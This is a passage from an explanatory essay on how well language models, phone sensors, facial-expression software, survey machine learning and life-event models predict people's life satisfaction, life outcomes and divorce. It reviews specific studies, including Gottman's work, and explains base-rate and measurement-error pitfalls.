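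Regular recordings may be more useful, because they can show how a person changes. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 adults to record a one-minute video each day for about two weeks, describing the day's most significant event. Six language models rated the transcripts for psychiatric symptoms, and the researchers averaged the six models' ratings. The average correlation between these ratings and participants' self-reports was 0.42 across people and 0.28 for day-to-day changes within a person. The ratings also agreed to some extent with clinical interviews, which don't depend on how people fill in scales. But the study measured symptoms rather than satisfaction, and someone without symptoms may still be dissatisfied.

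### Guessing satisfaction from a description

Researchers can also describe a person to a language model and ask how satisfied that person is likely to be. The model then relies on what it learned from its training text, not on ratings from the study. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tried this with 64,000 World Values Survey participants from 64 countries. They turned each person's answers on topics such as income, health and beliefs into a profile, and asked four language models to guess the person's life satisfaction.

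The models' guesses from the profiles were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression trained on other people's answers to the same survey. Ratings in this survey have a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points, so guessing the average for everyone would be wrong by about 1.8 points if the ratings followed a bell curve. The weakest model therefore did about as well as guessing the average, and the best was only about 0.2 points closer. The prompt may have caused some of the error, because it asked for a number from 0 to 10 although the survey's scale starts at 1.

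All the methods made their largest errors for the least satisfied people, whom a government would most want to find. The language models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for people's circumstances, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models placed most countries within half a point of it. The models gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people feel. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think this is because most training text comes from rich countries, and because the models rely on which ideas tend to appear together in writing.

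The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), describes a test of the second explanation using invented facts. The researchers gave the models fake research papers in which, for example, people who heard unicorn voices every day were more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. Three of the four models then gave intermediate predictions for people whose descriptions fell in between, such as those who kept an ancient dragon as a pet. The researchers took this as a sign that the models rely on similarity of wording. But a person with no other information might reasonably guess the same way, so the experiment provides little evidence of how models judge real lives.

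A more practical experiment gave Anthropic's Claude one true statement, that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied than people in most other regions. This reduced its errors for that region but did not eliminate them, and it also changed its predictions for Latin America and elsewhere.

Newer models do well at some of this. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six of them the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries. Each step up a ten-step income ladder went with 0.22 points more satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 points more in the models' estimates. The models also reproduced the finding that satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer people. But they understated the overall spread of satisfaction by between 24 per cent (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 60 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6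 Luna).

Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess for each person. For a well-fitted regression,

spread of predictions = correlation × spread of actual ratings

If a regression's predictions correlate with people's ratings at 0.5, the predictions will therefore be spread only half as widely as the ratings. This doesn't matter when the aim is to guess one person's score with as little error as possible, but it makes a count of unhappy people much too low. Suppose a group's average satisfaction is 7 and its ratings follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2.17, the typical spread Powdthavee found within income groups, about 8 per cent of people would be below 4. With GPT's standard deviation of 0.86, only about one person in 4,000 would be.

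### Phones and wearables

A phone can record how far someone travels, when the screen is on and how many calls they make, and a watch can add heart rate and sleep. In 2013 Robert LiKamWa and colleagues reported that they could estimate the daily mood of 32 people from their phone use with 66 per cent accuracy, rising to 93 per cent after two months of training on each person's own ratings. But when Joost Asselbergs and colleagues tried a similar method with 27 students in 2016, it did no better than simple baseline guesses.

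Some high accuracy figures come from flawed tests. A model trained on a woman's data from Monday to Thursday and tested on her data from Friday may learn to recognise her habits and predict her usual mood. It would then fail on a stranger. In a 2017 review of studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes, Sohrab Saeb and colleagues found that almost half had used data from the same people for both training and testing.

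Even a model that passes a fair test on new people from the same group may fail elsewhere. *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) combined data from 497 people, collected over several years, and compared 18 algorithms for detecting depression. None generalised well enough between datasets. In a companion paper, Xuhai Xu and colleagues used data from two institutions over two years and found that existing methods barely beat guessing the most common answer for everyone. Their new algorithm did only slightly better.

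Lakmal Meegahapola and colleagues (2023) collected about 329,000 mood reports from 678 students in eight countries. Models trained and tested in the same country, with some data from each student, had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.98 for telling good moods from bad. Even with such data, models did worse in countries they had not been trained on.

Better algorithms may not be enough to estimate wellbeing accurately, because the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. A student who stays at home all day may be depressed, while an accountant may be working from home. In 2024 Daniel Adler and colleagues found that the phone signals that predicted depression differed between demographic and economic groups, so their tool rated some groups with more depression as lower risk than groups with less. Training a model on each person's own data helps because it compares them with their own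 past, but they have to rate their wellbeing first, and again whenever their lives change.

### Faces and voices

Emotion-recognition software usually learns from pictures of faces that people have labelled as happy, angry and so on. The labels record what onlookers thought, and nobody may have asked the people in the pictures how they felt. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but Barrett says they do so less than 30 per cent of the time, and people also scowl when they aren't angry. The reviewers concluded that software might detect facial movements but not what they mean psychologically (Association for Psychological Science, *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns*, 2019).

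Suppose a man at work is angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowls during 30 per cent of his angry moments and 5 per cent of the rest of the time, perhaps when reading small print. Then only about a quarter of his scowling would happen while he was angry. Software that detected every scowl perfectly but reported each one as anger would be wrong about three times out of four.

Later work supports the review but does not show that faces are uninformative. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a study, published in 2021, of photographs of professional actors. The actors expressed the same emotion in many different ways, and similar faces did not reliably indicate the same emotion, though happiness, fear and surprise were somewhat more consistent than the others. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries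 and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as at weddings or sports events. This suggests that expressions carry some shared meaning, but people also smile at weddings to be polite, and the videos could not show what anyone felt.

Tone of voice tends to reveal how worked up speakers are more reliably than whether they are pleased, so delight and fury can sound alike.

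Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software may identify that someone is smiling, but not conclude that the person is happy. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. An employer therefore may not use a webcam to judge whether staff are miserable. The ban does not stop it from analysing the wording of their emails for the same purpose, although other laws, such as those on data protection, might.

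Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), confirms that the delay covers biometric systems. Companies that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission adopted final guidelines on these transparency rules on 20 July 2026.

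### When such estimates are worth having

The best argument for these estimates is that they can be fast and cheap and can cover many people at once. An annual survey would miss a two-month rise in loneliness. In April 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Johannes Eichstaedt, who worked with Jaidka, said in *Social media can provide insight into the well-being of a community* that no other data source could measure wellbeing across a whole population so quickly. Twitter data could show within days whether anxiety was rising in a particular area, while a survey might still be recruiting participants.

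Researchers have also become better at estimating wellbeing from social media posts. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes a move from analysing random samples of tweets to grouping tweets by author, so that a few prolific people don't dominate the result. Newer designs follow the same users over time. Twitter users are younger and more urban than Americans in general, but Jaidka and colleagues found that reweighting the Twitter data to match the census changed the correlations with survey results by no more than 0.10.

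These advantages depend on continuing to run surveys. Regular surveys could show when a model had become less accurate, for instance because people had started using "lol" differently, so that researchers could retrain it. The model's estimates would then cover the weeks and places that the surveys missed. Relying on a company's data is also risky. In 2023, Twitter ended the free access that much of this research had used.

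For one person, the savings are much smaller. A woman can rate her own life satisfaction in a few seconds, more accurately than a model could guess it from her Facebook posts. A model might still help by detecting that her diary entries have grown gloomier since spring, which she may not have noticed.

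## Predicting a person's life satisfaction and life course

Household surveys record far more about people than Facebook posts or phone logs do, including their income, health, marriage, housing, friendships and sometimes personality. If any data can predict how satisfied someone is with their life without asking them about it, these surveys should.

Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, using surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US between 2010 and 2018. German and British respondents rated their life satisfaction, and American respondents placed themselves on Cantril's ladder.

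The team compared linear regression, the usual method, with methods built from decision trees. A regression adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact about a person, so being married counts the same for everybody. A decision tree splits people into smaller and smaller groups with questions such as "Is she in good health?" and "Is she over 60?", then predicts the average of each group, so it can capture that marriage matters more for some people than for others. But a single tree easily fits chance patterns. A random forest therefore averages many trees (here 1,000), each grown on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, each trained to predict the errors that the earlier ones left.

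Oparina and colleagues built each model on 80 per cent of the people and scored it on the other 20 per cent. They did this once with standard facts, such as age, sex, income, health, marital status and work, and once with nearly everything in the survey, which meant 67 variables in the US and about 450 in each of the other two countries. The R² figures for regression and for gradient boosting, the best method, were:

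| Country | Regression, standard facts | Boosting, standard facts | Regression, nearly everything | Boosting, nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| UK | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| US | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Adding variables roughly doubled the R² whichever method the team used, while changing the method never raised it by more than about 0.03. With the longer list of variables, random forests did worse than plain regression in Germany and the US. Neural networks typically did no better than regression in early tests, so the team dropped them.

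The team argues that the gain from boosting is worthwhile because it is often similar to the loss from leaving people's health out of a regression. The comparison is accurate, but health adds only about 0.03 to the R² of the regression on standard facts, so it mostly shows how little any single fact contributes. The team concludes that current survey data allow an R² of at most about 0.30, which only the German data reached.

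To see which variables mattered, the researchers shuffled one variable at a time between people and measured how far the R² fell. Health, personal relationships, money and personality mattered most, as they had in decades of earlier research. The tree methods also estimated the shape of the relationship between income and satisfaction from the data. Among otherwise similar people, satisfaction stopped rising at a household income of about €50,000 a year in Germany and £40,000 in the UK, after adjusting for household size. The American data showed no such limit, but that survey puts everyone above $100,000 in a single band. These curves compare different people, so they don't show how a pay rise would affect any one person's satisfaction.

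### The noise ceiling

An R² of 0.30 sounds poor, but 1 was never possible, because the answers themselves contain random error. Suppose that

answer = settled satisfaction + error

where settled satisfaction is what a person would say on average if we could ask them many times, and the error is new each time and unrelated to anything else. Then

variance of answers = variance of settled satisfaction + variance of error

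If we ask the same people twice, the two sets of answers have only settled satisfaction in common, so

correlation between repeat answers = variance of settled satisfaction ÷ variance of answers

Now imagine a perfect model that knows everyone's settled satisfaction. It would still miss each answer by the error, so

R² of a perfect model = 1 − (variance of error ÷ variance of answers) = variance of settled satisfaction ÷ variance of answers

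The two results are the same, so the highest possible R² is the correlation between repeat answers, not its square. The square measures how well one noisy answer predicts another, and a perfect model would predict better than that. Oparina and colleagues take a correlation of 0.59 from earlier research, so no model should exceed an R² of about 0.6, and 0.30 is about half of that maximum.

The ceiling on how much a model could predict depends on the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys. It is too low if people's lives changed between the surveys, and too high if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

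### What this means for one person

Assume that life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1.8 points on the 0–10 scale. Someone who knows nothing about a woman and guesses the average will typically be wrong by 1.8 points. With a model,

typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − R²)

Predicting life satisfaction from the standard facts gives an R² of 0.13, which reduces the typical error to about 1.7 points. An R² of 0.30 would reduce it to 1.5, and a perfect model would still typically be off by about 1.15.

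So if the best model predicts 7 for her, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that she will answer between 5.5 and 8.5, and an answer of 4 would not be very surprising. Ranking people is somewhat easier. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, a model with an R² of 0.30 will correctly pick the more satisfied of two random people about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a model given only the standard facts.

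Errors this large matter much less for groups. Over 400 people, individual errors of 1.5 points average out to less than a tenth of a point, provided the model isn't wrong about all of them in the same direction. A council could reasonably use such a model to estimate the average satisfaction of a neighbourhood it hadn't surveyed, but not to decide which residents are unhappy.

By the reasoning above, asking a person the life satisfaction question once predicts their settled satisfaction slightly better than the model does from hundreds of other questions. One answer accounts for 59 per cent of the differences in people's settled satisfaction, and the model accounts for about 51 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.59).

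### Inputs that resemble the outcome

Some studies report much higher figures. *What Are the Most Important Predictors of Subjective Well-Being?*, by Margolis, Elder and colleagues, analysed 4,378 American adults' answers to hundreds of questions in a national study of midlife. The strongest predictor was environmental mastery, the sense of being able to manage one's life and surroundings. Its correlation with wellbeing was 0.74, so this trait alone gave an R² of 0.55. Self-esteem came next, at 0.71. The correlation was only 0.19 for being married and 0.13 for education.

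Part of the difference comes from a better outcome measure. Margolis and colleagues combined 38 questions about feelings and life satisfaction, which leaves less random error than a single question and so raises the limit on how accurately the outcome can be predicted. But their measure of life satisfaction includes seven questions about self-acceptance, and their list of feelings includes "proud", "confident" and "worthless", so a self-esteem questionnaire already measures a good part of the outcome. The researchers left out questions that seemed to repeat the outcome, but they acknowledge that relying entirely on self-reports probably inflates the correlations.

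People's satisfaction with parts of life, such as work or money, can predict their wellbeing better than facts about those parts. In Margolis and colleagues' data, people's opinion of their finances had a correlation of 0.49 with wellbeing, while a score built from more factual questions about their finances had a correlation of 0.26. The opinion therefore accounted for about 24% of the variation in wellbeing, and the score for about 7%. The opinion may carry real information, since a person knows whether her salary covers what she needs. But three other things also raise its correlation with wellbeing. Satisfaction with life is partly made up of satisfaction with its parts. A good mood on the day of the survey raises both ratings, which can even let a model exceed the noise ceiling, the usual limit that measurement error sets on accuracy, because the model is then predicting some of the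 error. And people tend to use rating scales in similar ways from one question to the next.

People's habits in using rating scales can produce a respectable R² on their own. Suppose these habits account for 20 per cent of the variation in every rating people give. If a researcher asks each person to rate ten things unrelated to their life satisfaction, such as ten films, the average of those ratings will predict life satisfaction with an R² of about 0.14. That is as high as any R² that Oparina and colleagues achieved with age, income, health, marriage and other variables.

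Oparina and colleagues left out satisfaction with parts of life, happiness, self-rated health and mental health questions as predictors, so their 0.30 is more informative than higher figures elsewhere. They did keep personality questions, and in the British data two of the three best predictors were whether people worry a lot and whether they feel very relaxed. It's hard to say whether those answers reflect personality or a state of mind. They help with prediction either way, but they are little use to an adviser because people can't easily decide to worry less.

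More recent results are similar. Saidane, Guelmami and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, compared six methods on a convenience sample of 1,479 adults from one region of Tunisia, using questionnaires on distress, compulsive internet use, exercise and the fear of being without a phone. The best R² for life satisfaction was 0.129, from linear regression and a closely related method. Distress alone had a correlation of −0.37 with life satisfaction, equivalent to an R² of about 0.14, so the other three questionnaires seem to have added nothing. For happiness, the best R² was 0.154, from a random forest that beat regression by 0.001. Margolis and colleagues also found that no machine-learning method significantly beat a simple form of regression.

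When so many methods agree, the algorithm is probably not what holds the predictions back.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Social scientists had met the same problem a few years earlier, in a contest to predict how children's and parents' lives would turn out. The data came from a study of several thousand American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In later rounds they also interviewed the children and their teachers, tested the children's abilities, and visited their homes.

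*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict outcomes for families when the child was 15. The age-15 answers existed in 2017, but outside researchers had not yet seen them. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and six age-15 outcomes for half of the families. Contestants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Everyone had the same data, and the organisers scored all the entries on families whose outcomes the contestants had never seen, so a disappointing result could not be blamed on one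 team's choice of method.

Among the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, the highest R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. These scores are slightly too high because the organisers picked the winners using the same families on which they reported the scores.

The organisers also built a benchmark from only four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was 9. The winning entries, which used thousands of variables and often elaborate methods, were only somewhat better. The size of a prediction's error depended mostly on which family it was for, and very little on which team made it.

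A model with an R² of only 0.05 can still be useful for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is hard to compare across the contest's outcomes, partly because some events were much rarer than others. Only 6 per cent of families in the training data had faced eviction. Suppose a model identifies a fifth of families whose risk is 18 per cent, while the rest have a risk of 3 per cent. Its R² would be only about 0.06, yet a charity with money to help one family in five could use it to reach more than half of the families who were going to face eviction, though most of the money would go to families who weren't.

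None of the six outcomes measured wellbeing. Hardship and eviction surely affect it, but even if a model predicted both perfectly, we would not know how the parents felt about their lives.

### Two kinds of error

Several of the organisers then went to find out why the predictions had failed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse at school than the best model predicted. They divide the error of any prediction into two parts:

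expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average of those people. Suppose many women give the same answers to every survey question. Their life satisfaction averages 7 with a variance of 3, and the model predicts 6.5 for them. The expected squared error is 3 + 0.5² = 3.25, and a better algorithm can remove only the 0.25 that comes from learning error.

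The error is "irreducible" only with these questions and this outcome. The researchers found several reasons for it in their interviews. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood and married parents with steady jobs. After the last survey the model could use, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school. A boy they call Charles usually did well at his online school, but in the term the survey happened to ask about, he was working in the basement, where he played video games. He reported an average grade of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

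Other relevant facts were already true when the data were collected but were not recorded. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble, but nobody had asked about neighbours like that. When asked how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the data did not distinguish her from a child who was just a bit distant from a parent.

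Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error, but it might increase learning error, because the model would have more quantities to estimate from the same number of families. If a researcher keeps only 1,000 of the contest's variables, and allows each to have an effect of its own and to interact with every other one, the model has 500,500 quantities to estimate. The contestants had grades for 2,121 children. Collecting data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

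This suggests that models miss half of the predictable variation in life satisfaction mostly because they lack information. Boosting and regression gave similar results, while new variables helped a great deal. It also shows that Oparina and colleagues gave their models a fairly easy task. The inputs came from the same survey wave as the outcome, so hardly anything like the death of Bella's father could happen in between. Forecasting someone's satisfaction several years ahead should be harder, unless the inputs include their current satisfaction. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy for most predictions of this kind, except over very short periods or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts it well.

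### Life histories as language

The contest used survey data on a few thousand families. Transformers, the kind of neural network that underlies ChatGPT, can learn from sequences of events as well as from tables. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish government registers covering about six million people. They treated each life as a text and each event, such as a diagnosis, a new job, a change of income or a move, as a word.

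The main test was to predict whether people aged 30 to 55 would survive from 2016 to 2020, according to the Prince George Citizen's *Artificial intelligence can predict human life experiences, study finds*. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reports that these predictions were more than 78 per cent accurate, much more accurate than those from actuarial tables and other machine-learning methods. It also reports about 73 per cent accuracy in predicting who would leave Denmark.

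Nearly everyone of that age survives four years, so predicting that nobody dies would be right far more than 78 per cent of the time. The figure makes sense as a score that gives equal weight to the people who died and the people who lived. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 die and the model is right about 78 per cent of each group. It will flag 78 of the people who die and 2,178 of those who don't, so only about 3 or 4 per cent of the people it flags will die. The predictions could help an insurer or a health service, but a flag would be weak evidence that a particular person will die.

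Life2vec also predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire, which is the closest the project came to predicting wellbeing. Scientific American calls the early signs promising.

Life2vec had to learn its language of events from scratch, which takes data on millions of people. A newer approach writes the records out in ordinary words, so that researchers can start from a language model already trained on text about things like nursing and divorce. In *The Book of Life approach*, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give the example of James, who lived in Amsterdam, moved to Leeuwarden for six months and came back. Text can describe this in three sentences, but fitting it into one row of a table, alongside the histories of the people he lived with, is awkward and loses detail. Their software wrote more than 100 million such "books of life", each about three pages long, for four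 million Dutch residents. They note that the records behind these books contain nothing about people's subjective experience.

In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) trained an existing language model further on books of life for six million people. The resulting model, Cruijff, predicted who would have a child more accurately than a simple demographic benchmark. Its accuracy improved when they added a tree-based model's predictions to the text, which suggests that the tree-based model used information in the tables that the language model did not get from the books. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) applied a similar method to predicting house moves in Sweden.

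A Dutch contest allows a direct comparison of the methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 researchers who predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey that had recorded the outcome for 1,382 people, and others used government registers on about six million. The organisers scored the entries with F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents whom the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

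On the register data, gradient boosting scored highest, at 0.59. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, and a regression on basic demographic facts scored 0.19. But even the winning model found only 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 45 per cent of those it predicted would have a child did not.

The best survey model, also based on boosted trees, scored 0.76 with a tiny fraction of the data. Part of its lead came from the survey's larger share of new parents, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When the organisers corrected for this, the score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the score from the registers. As with life satisfaction, the survey's advantage came largely from asking people directly, in this case whether and when they wanted a child, which no register records. A regression using only that answer scored 0.64 on the uncorrected survey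 data, and most entries did not score higher.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on how accurately births can be predicted. Predictions of life satisfaction are limited by noisy answers, whereas births are easy to record accurately but depend partly on luck in conception and pregnancy. The team simulated couples who all acted on their intentions, with biology determining the rest, and found that knowing those intentions perfectly would give an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best models scored well below that. Training on more people would hardly have helped, since the register model's gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 cases. Language models have improved greatly since the 2024 contest, so they might come out ahead in a rerun. But a stronger model using the registers would still lack data on what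 people want.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, applied the text approach to a survey instead of government records. They took 65,606 people from the German panel that Oparina and colleagues also used, and wrote each life as a list of dated events of 20 types, including job changes, marriages, births, diagnoses and death. They then fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on 18 tasks, such as predicting the next event, filling in a missing one or putting a shuffled life back in order. They tested it on people it had not seen. For the next event in a person's life, the results were:

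| Model | Right event | Right event and age | Typical error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| Gradient boosting | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

The language model's advantage is mostly in predicting when events happen, and the design of the comparison may explain some of it. The boosted trees predicted age by regression, which estimates the average. If a man is equally likely to change jobs this year or in four years, the average is two years from now, which is certain to be wrong. A language model predicts one of the two likely years and is right half the time. Still, the language model beat the transformer trained from scratch on every measure, which supports the idea that a model benefits from having already learned what the events mean.

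The model was weakest on relationships. When the researchers deleted one event from a life and asked the model what was missing, it identified the end of military service, which has to come eventually, every time. It identified a divorce only half the time and the start of a new relationship 17 per cent of the time.

LifeSentence is the only one of these projects that tested a model on life satisfaction. In one of its 18 tasks, the model received a person's events, age and sex, and had to reconstruct their yearly income, job prestige, and satisfaction with their health and their life. On average, the reconstructed satisfaction ratings fell after a diagnosis, as people's real ratings did, but they were too high throughout. The model worked from a complete list of past events, so this was not a forecast. Liu and colleagues give no score for how close it came to individual people's ratings.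 They add that the model generates a single future without estimating how likely it is, and that this has to change before anyone uses it to advise individuals.

A proper test looks feasible, because researchers can already link the Dutch survey to the registers, and the survey covers subjective matters, including the quality of people's relationships. A contest to predict life satisfaction would show how much a full administrative record adds to what people say about themselves. The best possible accuracy would probably be lower than for births, because chance would affect both what happens to people and the number they choose when asked how satisfied they are.

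## Predicting whether a couple will be happy or separate

LifeSentence identified a missing divorce only half the time, perhaps because a list of dated events doesn't show how two people treat each other. The American psychologist John Gottman built his career on measuring that. He reported that he could film a couple for a few minutes and predict with about 90 per cent accuracy whether they would divorce. If he was right, the woman who is unsure about her boyfriend could find out in a quarter of an hour whether the relationship was likely to last.

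### Fifteen minutes on tape

In the 1970s, Gottman and a few others began filming couples as they argued. Until then, researchers had mostly asked couples how they argued. In Gottman's laboratory at the University of Washington, spouses sat facing each other and discussed a disagreement for 15 minutes while sensors tracked their pulse. Coders then labelled the tape, drawing fine distinctions in words, tone of voice and facial expression. According to Slate's *Can you really predict the success of a marriage in 15 minutes* (2010), Gottman noticed that people who are flirting often turn their lips down because they are trying not to smile, and that many smiles that look real accompany bad feelings.

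John Gottman thought the four most damaging habits were criticism (blaming the partner's character, as in "You are so selfish"), contempt, defensiveness, and stonewalling (giving no sign of listening). The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* calls contempt the greatest predictor of divorce.

Several studies of couples reported highly accurate predictions. In 1992 Gottman and two colleagues interviewed 52 married couples about their history together and filmed each couple having a short argument. The Gottman Institute says they could predict with over 94 per cent accuracy which couples would still be together three years later. A 1998 study of 57 newlywed couples reported 83 per cent accuracy. Gottman also claimed an average of 91 per cent over three studies, using as little as five minutes of tape. In 2000 the University of Washington published *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce,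 marital stability with 87 percent accuracy*.

### Formulas fitted after the fact

Gottman waited until he knew which of the 57 newlywed couples had divorced, then used a computer to find the equation that best separated the divorced, happy and unhappy couples by their coded behaviour. Laurie Abraham, who wrote the Slate article, had assumed that he sorted the couples at the start and checked years later whether he was right. According to Abraham, he never tested an equation on new couples, and each paper had a new one.

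An equation fitted in this way can look accurate by luck, just as answers to 50 unrelated questions can seem to predict 60 people's happiness. Luck can't have helped Gottman that much, because his equations used fewer variables and he had reasons for choosing them. But it could still have helped, because he had many behaviours to choose from and few divorces to fit.

In 2001 the psychologists Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep showed how much luck could contribute to a prediction's accuracy. They fitted a formula to ordinary facts about couples, such as education and employment, without watching them argue. According to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's summary, quoted in Thingfinder's blog post *When claimed expertise is a mask for a lucrative business* (2020), the formula was right for about 90 per cent of the couples used to build it, which matches Gottman's figures, and about 70 per cent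 of new couples. Their data did not record divorces, so they were predicting low scores on a measure of marital stability.

Alexander goes too far in concluding that Gottman's claims are baseless. Heyman and Slep measured how much accuracy their own formula lost on new couples. A formula based on filmed arguments might lose less or more, and nobody can know which until someone tests one on new couples.

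The Gottman Institute replies that in six of Gottman's seven studies, he began with a hypothesis about which factors lead to divorce, predicted who would divorce, and followed the couples to find out. It says only the earliest study searched for patterns afterwards. Choosing the factors beforehand limits how much luck can raise the accuracy. But if the computer still sets the weight of each factor and the cutoff between likely and unlikely to divorce after the outcomes are known, the measured accuracy will be too high. In *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), Gottman and Robert Levenson call their own model "post hoc". They built it from the 21 couples, out of 79, who had divorced over 14 years.

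The Institute also says that other teams have replicated some of the findings. They may well have replicated the link between contempt and divorce, for example, but that would not support the 90 per cent figure, because a real link can be much too weak to predict that accurately which couples will divorce. The Institute now makes a more modest claim about the 94 per cent figure, which is that Gottman can say that a couple is behaving like the couples in the 1992 study who went on to divorce.

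### What a warning is worth

An accuracy figure can mislead even when it comes from a fair test, because most couples don't separate within any given few years. Suppose 100 of 1,000 couples will separate, and a method predicts correctly for 80 per cent of those who will and 80 per cent of those who won't. It would predict that 260 couples will separate, and 180 of those predictions would be wrong.

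| | Will separate | Will stay together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test warns of separation | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Test gives no warning | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 260 couples as likely to separate, but 180 of them would stay together, so 69 per cent of its warnings are false. Even a test that was right 90 per cent of the time, both for couples who separate and for couples who stay together, would flag 90 couples correctly and 90 wrongly. Abraham did a similar calculation for Gottman's newlyweds, using a divorce rate of 16 per cent, and found that 43 per cent of the warnings would be right.

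Overall accuracy hides this problem. The first test classifies 800 of 1,000 couples correctly, but predicting that every couple will stay together would be correct for 900. The Gottman Institute argues that Gottman could not have been guessing by describing an urn with 130 white balls, for newlywed couples who stayed married, and 17 red ones, for couples who divorced. It says that someone picking blindly would have almost no chance of sorting them with 90 per cent accuracy. However, someone who called every ball white would be right 88 per cent of the time.

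This person would also miss every divorce, so the test is still useful. Of the couples it flags, 31 per cent separate, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the others. A charity could use it to decide which couples to offer a free counselling session, since a couple who didn't need the session would lose only an evening. But being flagged is not a good enough reason for the woman to leave her boyfriend, because most flagged couples stay together.

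### Perfect scores from small datasets

Computer scientists have reported higher accuracy than Gottman. In *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning*, Fareed, Raza and colleagues (2022) combined three machine-learning methods and reached 100 per cent accuracy. They used a public dataset of 170 people's answers to 54 questions based on Gottman's theory, such as whether the partners enjoy holidays together or humiliate each other. Other teams have reached 98 or 99 per cent on similar data.

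Fareed and colleagues tested their model on only 34 people it had not been trained on. About half of the 170 participants were already divorced, so the model learned to distinguish people describing a failed marriage from people describing a current one. A woman who has divorced her husband is unlikely to say that she enjoyed their holidays, even if she would have said so five years earlier. A low score may therefore be a result of the divorce rather than an early sign of it.

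The even split between divorced and married people also makes the task look easier. Fareed and colleagues put the American divorce rate at about 17 a year for every 1,000 married women. At that rate, if a test were right for 97 per cent of the women who would divorce in the coming year and 97 per cent of those who would not, about 64 per cent of its predictions of divorce would be false.

*Divorce prediction using machine learning algorithms in Ha’il region, KSA* reports accuracies of 80 to 92 per cent from the same questionnaire in Saudi Arabia, and suggests that government ministries could use it to screen families. A ministry that did so would be warning couples based on a test that may only detect marriages that are already over.

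### Forty-three datasets

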